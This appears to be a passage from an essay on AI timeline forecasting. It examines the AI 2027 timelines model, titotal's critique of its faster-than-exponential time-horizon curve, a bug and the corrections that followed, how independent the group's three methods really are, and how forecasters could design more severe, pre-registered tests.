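*AI 2027* came with a separate timelines model, which forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder. One of its two methods extended METR's trend in time horizons. In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a long attack on the model. titotal mainly objected to a curve on which horizons grow faster than exponentially, to which Eli Lifland had given a 45% weight. titotal argued that the choice of curve was arbitrary, that little evidence supported it, and that many other curves fitted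 the same data but led to very different futures.

The mathematics of such curves shows why the choice matters. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes d months and each later doubling takes a fraction s less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

d × (1 − (1 − s)^n) / s

months. With s above zero, the total never exceeds d/s however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date. The table uses an invented first doubling of five months.

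| Each doubling is shorter by | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary exponential) | 15 months | 50 months | 100 months |
| 5% | 14 months | 40 months | 64 months |
| 10% | 14 months | 33 months | 44 months |
| 20% | 12 months | 22 months | 25 months |

The four curves are less than three months apart after three doublings, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide, but more than two years apart after ten. The data therefore hardly constrain s, even though s largely determines the forecast. It also makes the distance to the goal matter surprisingly little. In the 20% row, a goal a thousand times further away takes only about three months longer to reach.

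titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it gave implausible values for the past, both for how much AI had been speeding up research and for time horizons. Nobody has to wait for the future to do this, and in this case it exposed a mistake. The AI Futures Project traced most of the problem to a bug in its code. With the bug fixed, the research figures looked much better, and so did the faster-than-exponential curve for horizons, although the ordinary exponential looked worse. The group admitted that it had been lucky, because it hadn't run this check before publishing.

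Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but rejected most of the critique. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly change their overall median, and later added that it plausibly might. Correcting the bug alone delayed the model's median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the group itself, moved the result with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

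The group defended the curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If AI can reach that point with a finite amount of effective compute, horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. The group also argued that long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

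These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend eventually, but they don't show whether it bends at one-day tasks or one-century tasks, and the forecast depends on that. Lifland agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the model, but he thought the realistic alternative was intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model was better. One reader objected that if a result is so sensitive to parameters that its authors picked by feel, "you might as well draw the graph by hand".

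That goes too far, because a model makes its assumptions visible, which is how titotal could find a nine-month error in this one. Kokotajlo also moved his own median to 2028 largely because of the model, so it did more than illustrate what he already believed. But the group later conceded much of titotal's point. In August 2026 it said a major weakness of forecasting from time horizons is that strong disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth leads to "vastly different predictions." It then gave most weight to coding uplift, where the shape of the curve matters less.

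### Three methods, one answer

The group used three methods to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that they gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head, and the group did the calculations afterwards.

The three methods measure different things, but they have a lot in common:

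- Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all of them.
- Each method sets just one part of a single larger model, the level of capability at which an Automated Coder arrives. The rest of the model, including the growth of computing power and AI's contribution to its own development, is the same every time.
- All three express that level in effective compute, which the model converts directly into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index is wrong about how fast AI is improving, the three dates move together.
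- The most important numbers are judgements, such as how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have or how soon revenue growth will slow.

The group warned that it might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when it chose the parameters. It tried not to look at the results first, although Lifland did look at those of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. Not looking reduces the bias but can't remove it, because someone who has believed for years that an Automated Coder will arrive in about 2027 will tend to guess that it will arrive at the levels of revenue and uplift that AI companies might reach by then.

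A standard formula gives a rough idea of what the agreement is worth. If the errors of three equally good methods have a correlation of r with one another, the methods together are as informative as

3 / (1 + 2r)

independent ones. With no correlation that is three. With a correlation of 0.7, which seems plausible here, it is 1.25. An error of 18 months in each method would then shrink to about 16 months in the average, whereas independent methods would cut it to about ten.

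Two further reasons cast doubt on the idea that the data forced the methods to agree. First, Lifland used the same three methods, and his overall median was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, so the date depends more on who chooses the parameters than on which method they use. Second, METR's November estimate for Anthropic fell far outside what the group expected from its model. If METR is right, agreement between the methods gave no protection against a surprise that affected the model they share.

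The agreement made Kokotajlo only slightly more confident than the model. To deserve more weight, another method would need different data and preferably a different forecaster. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, mentions research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, as one candidate. The group doesn't yet use it as an indicator of timelines, but a start-up called P-Zero Research has begun to measure it.

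### Making the next test count

Forecasters can learn much more from future evidence if they write down what each causal model predicts before the data arrive. A useful prediction includes a probability or a range as well as a central figure, since the revenue miss gave a factor of 3.6 or 1.7 depending on how much error the forecasters expected. It should also name the source that will be used to check it. The AI Futures Project named its survey of public attention in advance, so readers could see that the prediction had failed.

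Holding back data to test a model is harder in AI forecasting than in most sciences because the series are so short. Holding out one of three annual revenue figures means giving up a third of the evidence, the kind of waste Steele and Werndl object to. A forecaster can avoid most of this loss by fitting the model to the earlier figures, scoring it on the later ones, and then refitting it to everything for the next forecast. The score applies to the first fit, not the refitted model. This works best if a colleague who hasn't followed the later figures does the first fit, because knowing them can influence the choice of curve.

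Rivals should help to choose the tests. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it, and people who believe the hypothesis is false are the most likely to think of such a test. Rising revenue was never a severe test of *AI 2027*, because sceptics expected it too. titotal's backwards run was a more severe test, and it revealed a bug that the model's builders had missed. Naming the tests in advance also prevents forecasters from choosing them after seeing the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a study that compared many childhood experiences with later behaviour and found several strong correlations, as it probably would have by chance. Similarly, if a scenario has 20 indicators and each has a 25% chance of looking on track by luck, about five will, and an author who reported only those five would seem to have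 a perfect record.

A single indicator can still mislead, because each side can explain away one bad result by adjusting some other belief. Narayanan therefore proposes comparing whole worldviews using indicators that both sides accept. One way is to ask each side how likely it thinks each combination of results is. The probabilities below are invented.

| By the end of 2027 | Research-first view | Slow-diffusion view | Likelihood ratio |
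|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up a lot, and AI use outside programming jumps | 35% | 5% | 7 |
| AI research speeds up a lot, but use outside programming grows slowly | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |
| AI research doesn't speed up much, but use outside programming jumps | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Neither happens | 20% | 70% | 0.3 |

Each column must add up to 100%, so neither side can claim to have expected everything. The combinations also prevent double counting when a single better model causes both results. The table would be more useful if both sides first agreed on what "a lot" and "a jump" mean, preferably as numbers an outsider can check.

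Forecasters also need to record why they made each revision. A median can move because of new data, a corrected mistake, a conversation with a colleague or a changed definition, and only the first is new information about the world. The AI Futures Project used to be unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its members assumed they wouldn't. In August 2026 it decided to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as was technically feasible. A member who had been allowing for regulation would then have to move their date earlier, even if they had learned nothing about AI since the last update. Other forecasters who shortened their own timelines in response would be reacting to a change in what the project was forecasting.
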